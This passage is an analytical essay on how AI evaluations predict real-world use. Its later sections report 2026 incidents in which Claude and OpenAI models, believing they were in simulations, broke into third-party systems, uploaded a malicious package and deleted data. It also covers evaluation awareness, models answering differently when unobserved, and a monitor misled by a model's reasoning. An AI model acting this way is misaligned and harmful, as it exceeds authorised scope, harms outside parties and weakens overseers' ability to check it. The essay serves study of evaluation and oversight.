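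When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. They chose care no better than the control group did, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

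The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers examined closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then chose among about two suggestions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and did little better than chance. This was a case of what Pinch called testing the user, and the problem had not shown up in the tests without users. On MedQA, a benchmark of medical examination questions, models sometimes scored above 80% on a topic where their users scored below 20%.

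The researchers also tried a test that looked more like real use, in which GPT-4o played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and their performance on a scenario was unrelated to people's performance on it. The test's resemblance to real use was therefore a poor guide to its predictive value. Applying the human study's results to real use also requires a projection, since its participants were neither ill nor frightened. The study used models from 2024, and Bean and colleagues leave open whether newer ones would help their users more.

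METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares an automated check of software with the judgement of maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts and then have to maintain its code. The automated check comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. A model writes a change to the code, and a grader runs tests on it. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

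METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also mixed in 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for their strictness. Even then, the rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' changes that passed automated scoring. Some of these had poor style, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the original problem.

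METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after review. The maintainers reviewed the changes without their usual automated checks. They also rejected a third of the human-written changes, which suggests that real use has no single fixed standard to check a benchmark against.

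An automated grader may also reject correct solutions, because programmers write its tests to check one particular change, as OpenAI explains in *Separating signal from noise*. METR found this on only one of the 27 problems it checked for it, but Epoch AI, in *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the whole benchmark "Flawed".

Another approach is to build the test out of paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, running at high effort, succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both reached about 21%.

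These projects are much closer to paid work than examination questions are. But a client with a new job can treat 41.3% as the chance that the agent will do it well only if she assumes that her job is typical of the projects in the index and that she would judge the result as the evaluators did. The index also shows that a projection from failure can quickly become outdated. The 2.5% result was good evidence that the agents of 2025 could do almost no freelance work, but this was no longer true of agents a year later. The medical and software studies call for the same caution, because their newest models also date from 2025 or earlier. They show that a large gap between test and use can exist, but not how large it is for current models.

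### Rankings and scores

Many people who use benchmarks only want to know which of several models is better. Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist who also worked on *Measurement to Meaning*, argues in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can identify the better model even when its scores are misleading. The argument relies on a 2019 study in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order.

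This is a good defence, because a ranking depends on a weaker similarity judgement than a score does. Test and use may differ a great deal, as long as the differences affect all the models about equally. A fresh set of harder pictures seems to have met that condition. Training aimed at a particular test doesn't meet it, since some developers do more of it than others, and Koyejo accepts that it can distort the ranking. Switching from questionnaires to behaviour can also distort it. Jung and colleagues (2026), whom Reynolds cites, ranked language models by their answers to psychological tests designed for people. For sexism and racism, these rankings ran opposite to rankings based on how the models behaved in related tasks.

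Model rankings do not always agree even from one benchmark to another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often agreed only weakly, perhaps because their designers meant different things by the same word. BBQ is supposed to measure social bias, but when the researchers scored it by accuracy, its rankings were closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of the other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model.

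Tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked models as similarly as tests of the same capability did. This gives Koyejo some support, because a model that does well on one such test will probably do well on others. But it also suggests that the tests do not measure separate abilities, and the benchmarks were compared only with each other, not with real use.

A ranking also cannot show whether the best model is good enough. A company that doubts a benchmark can run a pilot before it commits, as Koyejo points out, but a regulator often has to decide in advance, and other people suffer if the decision is wrong. A ranking of models also leaves out the option of using none of them. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming conditions on its own. GPT-4o's users named slightly more conditions than Llama 3's users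 did, though the difference was within the margin of error. The control group, which was not assigned a chatbot, did better than the users of any of the three.

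## When AI models recognise tests, and when tests reach the real world

A rubber O-ring seals or leaks in the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently under test. The company had fitted them with software that detected official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them, a fraud that came to light in September 2015. Passing the test therefore showed that the cars could run cleanly, but not that they did so on the road.

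Volkswagen needed engineers to write that software, whereas an AI model may learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, whether or not it then acts differently. This ability makes the similarity judgement much harder. An aircraft engine cannot detect a test, so a difference in its colour is harmless. But a model can use almost any difference as a clue, including the phrasing of a message, and a difference that looked harmless matters if it changes what the model does.

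### Recognising a test and acting on it

An evaluator who records only what a model does cannot distinguish a well-behaved model from one that behaves well because it has recognised the test. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the testing of a new model, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. It asks readers to consider the lack of observed failures alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

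Anthropic measured both whether models recognised tests and how they behaved for *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which it wrote after some of its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. An automated auditor simulated an internet and set each model a capture-the-flag exercise, where the goal is to find a piece of secret text on a target machine. The model could solve the exercise only by going outside the permitted scope. The researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. They also read the model's written reasoning to see what kind of environment it thought it was in.

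Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5. In every harmful run, the model had written that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 usually treated the whole environment as simulated, but in 24% of its harmful runs it accepted that the infrastructure was real and decided that the people it met were bots or actors.

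If H means that a model does severe harm and F that it calls the situation fake, then

P(H) = P(F) × P(H | F) + P(not F) × P(H | not F).

In these runs, the models caused harm only after calling the situation fake, so the harm rate was the rate of calling it fake multiplied by the rate of harm once they had. It follows that Mythos 5 called something fake in at least 82% of its runs. The newer models called the situation fake less often and caused harm less often when they did.

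A projection to real use must account separately for how often a model calls a situation fake and how often it then does harm. Suppose one model calls a third of its tests fake and does harm in all of those, while another calls every test fake and does harm in a third. Both do harm in 33% of tests. If each model in deployment mistakes one real situation in 100 for a simulation, and otherwise behaves as it did in the test, the first will do harm in one situation in 100 and the second in one in 300.

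A simulated test cannot produce the figure of one in a hundred, because a model that calls a simulation fake is always right. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and is cautious about applying the results to the real world. The auditor also tries to provoke bad behaviour, and a language model writes the supposedly human messages, which may give the test away.

These models did harm only when they thought the situation was fake. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model will behave better when it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. An evaluator who finds signs that a model recognised a test therefore does not know whether its score is too good or too bad.

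### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Mistaking real use for a test can do far more damage than recognising a test correctly. Anthropic disclosed three such cases on 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and disclosed a fourth in September. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. A configuration mistake had left the internet open to the models, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

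| Model | What it took its surroundings to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | A replica of the whole internet, until it realised its mistake | Broke into third-party systems, then stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that the exercise included | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
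| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Mostly machines belonging to the exercise | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abandon its task |

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had apparently believed that the real targets they attacked were simulated. By September it had withdrawn this explanation. It now judges the behaviour misaligned, meaning the models themselves behaved in ways their developer did not want, and says it should not have relied only on what Claude said it believed. It faults the models for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to suit what it is doing, and for recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the exercise.

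The evidence against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Researchers showed separate copies of the model individual items the original had seen, without the preceding context, and the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The researchers also reran the incident from chosen points with clearer signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the proof was unambiguous. If the attack had resulted from a sincere mistake, clearer signs should have changed the model's actions sooner.

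Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It correctly identified the company as real but hardly considered whether it had permission to attack. When researchers added clues that it lacked permission, it attacked much less often. Making models better at telling tests from reality would not fix this fault, because Opus 4.7 had already got that right.

The testers bear some of the responsibility, since they gave the models false information, and Anthropic accepts that a properly isolated environment would have prevented the incidents. Training may also have contributed. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website or application was not real, which was true in training.

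### Does the EU AI Act cover an escaped test?

In a similar incident in July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable models, then sent both companies requests for information. Whether the Act applies depends on what counts as a test.

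Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says this plainly covers the incidents. He told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Act is not enforceable during testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

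Scannell classifies an activity by what the company was doing, while the official classifies it by where its effects occurred. The wording of the Act supports Scannell on this point. It defines putting an AI system into service as supplying it for first use for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended the models to break into Hugging Face.

Article 2(8) also says that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This provision appears to be meant for planned trials, so it may not settle the matter against the companies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* requires a plan for such trials of high-risk systems, stating where the test will take place, how long it will last and which people it will involve. A test that reached the real world by accident would have no such plan.

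The Commission has a better argument in the duties that developers owe over a model's whole life. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. But its guidance also says that the Act doesn't cover research and development before release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, suggests a way to reconcile the two statements. He thinks that early testing arguably falls outside the Act, but that if the Act covers a model, its developer's duties include managing risks that arise before release. On this reading, the Commission has a stronger case over Mythos 5, which Anthropic counts among its production models, than it would over a research model that never reached the market.

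*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing a Bloomberg story, reports that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January. Even if the exclusion applies, the companies are still subject to other laws. A legal non-profit has already sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

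### Tests that change their surroundings

Marres and Stark note that people sometimes call an earlier action a test to excuse it. They argue mainly that the relation between testing and society has changed. Sociologists of the 1980s, such as MacKenzie, studied specialised test sites and looked for the social conventions inside them. Marres and Stark think this approach misses trials of new technology in city streets, experiments on the users of online platforms and randomised trials in villages, which they say "directly and deliberately modify the social environment". They recommend studying what a test generates, which may include further tests, rather than what it resolves.

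The Claude incidents show why this advice is useful. Fifteen systems installed the malicious package. The exercises also led to new monitors and tests, an outside investigation and inquiries by regulators, none of which would appear in a table of capture-the-flag scores.

But the incidents give less support to the historical claim, because the testers had meant to keep the exercises apart from the world and the modification was not deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts a separate case that comes closer, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model then took unauthorised actions. Even in that case, nobody had intended to change anything outside the test.

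Tests that alter the society around them are not new either. Marres and Stark note that MacKenzie's chapter on missile accuracy opens with the people of Kwajalein, whom the Pentagon had moved off their island to make room for the tests. They were living in crowded conditions on a much smaller island, without a reliable water supply. MacKenzie's analysis of testing then leaves them out. The missile tests had still changed these people's lives, so part of what Marres and Stark describe is a change in what sociologists study.

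### New tests, monitoring and investigation

Developers can make prospective tests more realistic by building them from records of what models have done, which should contain fewer artificial clues than invented scenarios. Anthropic replayed the incident transcripts up to the point just before a harmful act and had models take the next turn. On the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 refrained from the harmful act about 23% of the time, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Opus 5. But on the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never refrained.

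Anthropic warns about two assumptions behind replays. One is that a model will treat another model's past actions as it would its own, and the other is that one turn is a fair guide to a run that may last many hours. Any test built from past records also relies on the assumption that the next dangerous situation will resemble the recorded ones.

OpenAI drew on the Hugging Face incident to build an evaluation that checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra improved on Sol in that evaluation, but Anthropic's results show that a model's behaviour in one scenario may reveal little about its behaviour in another. None of Anthropic's production models, including Mythos 5, attacked in the company's simplified version of the Hugging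 Face attack. Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of the capture-the-flag runs, yet a developer who had only the Hugging Face result could have cleared it.

Monitoring in deployment is a form of current testing, and it does not require evaluators to imagine every situation beforehand. Anthropic ran its monitors over the incident transcripts to see what they would have caught. The monitors designed to block escapes from a test environment as they happen worked reliably. Another new monitor, a language model that reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the figure rose to about 50%. This kind of monitor has to judge whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use, and here it had adopted the judgement of the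 model it was supposed to check.

Retrospective testing starts from something that has happened, but investigators have to find it first. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. Its second covered 481 million, of which an initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. One can conclude that there were no others as serious only by assuming that the scan picked up the relevant signs and that Claude can recognise misconduct by other Claude models.

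Investigators can also question the model, which they cannot do with an O-ring. But Mythos 5's answers were more likely to admit possible harm when it was told that no outside observer would see them. METR will investigate independently, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

The search for a cause led back to Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had been trained partly on exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. Employees found the other version much more usable. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a version on a wider range of such exercises and scored it for biased reasoning from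 1 (best) to 10. That version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. These scores came from simulated scenarios, so the case for the proposed remedy again depends on projecting from test to use.
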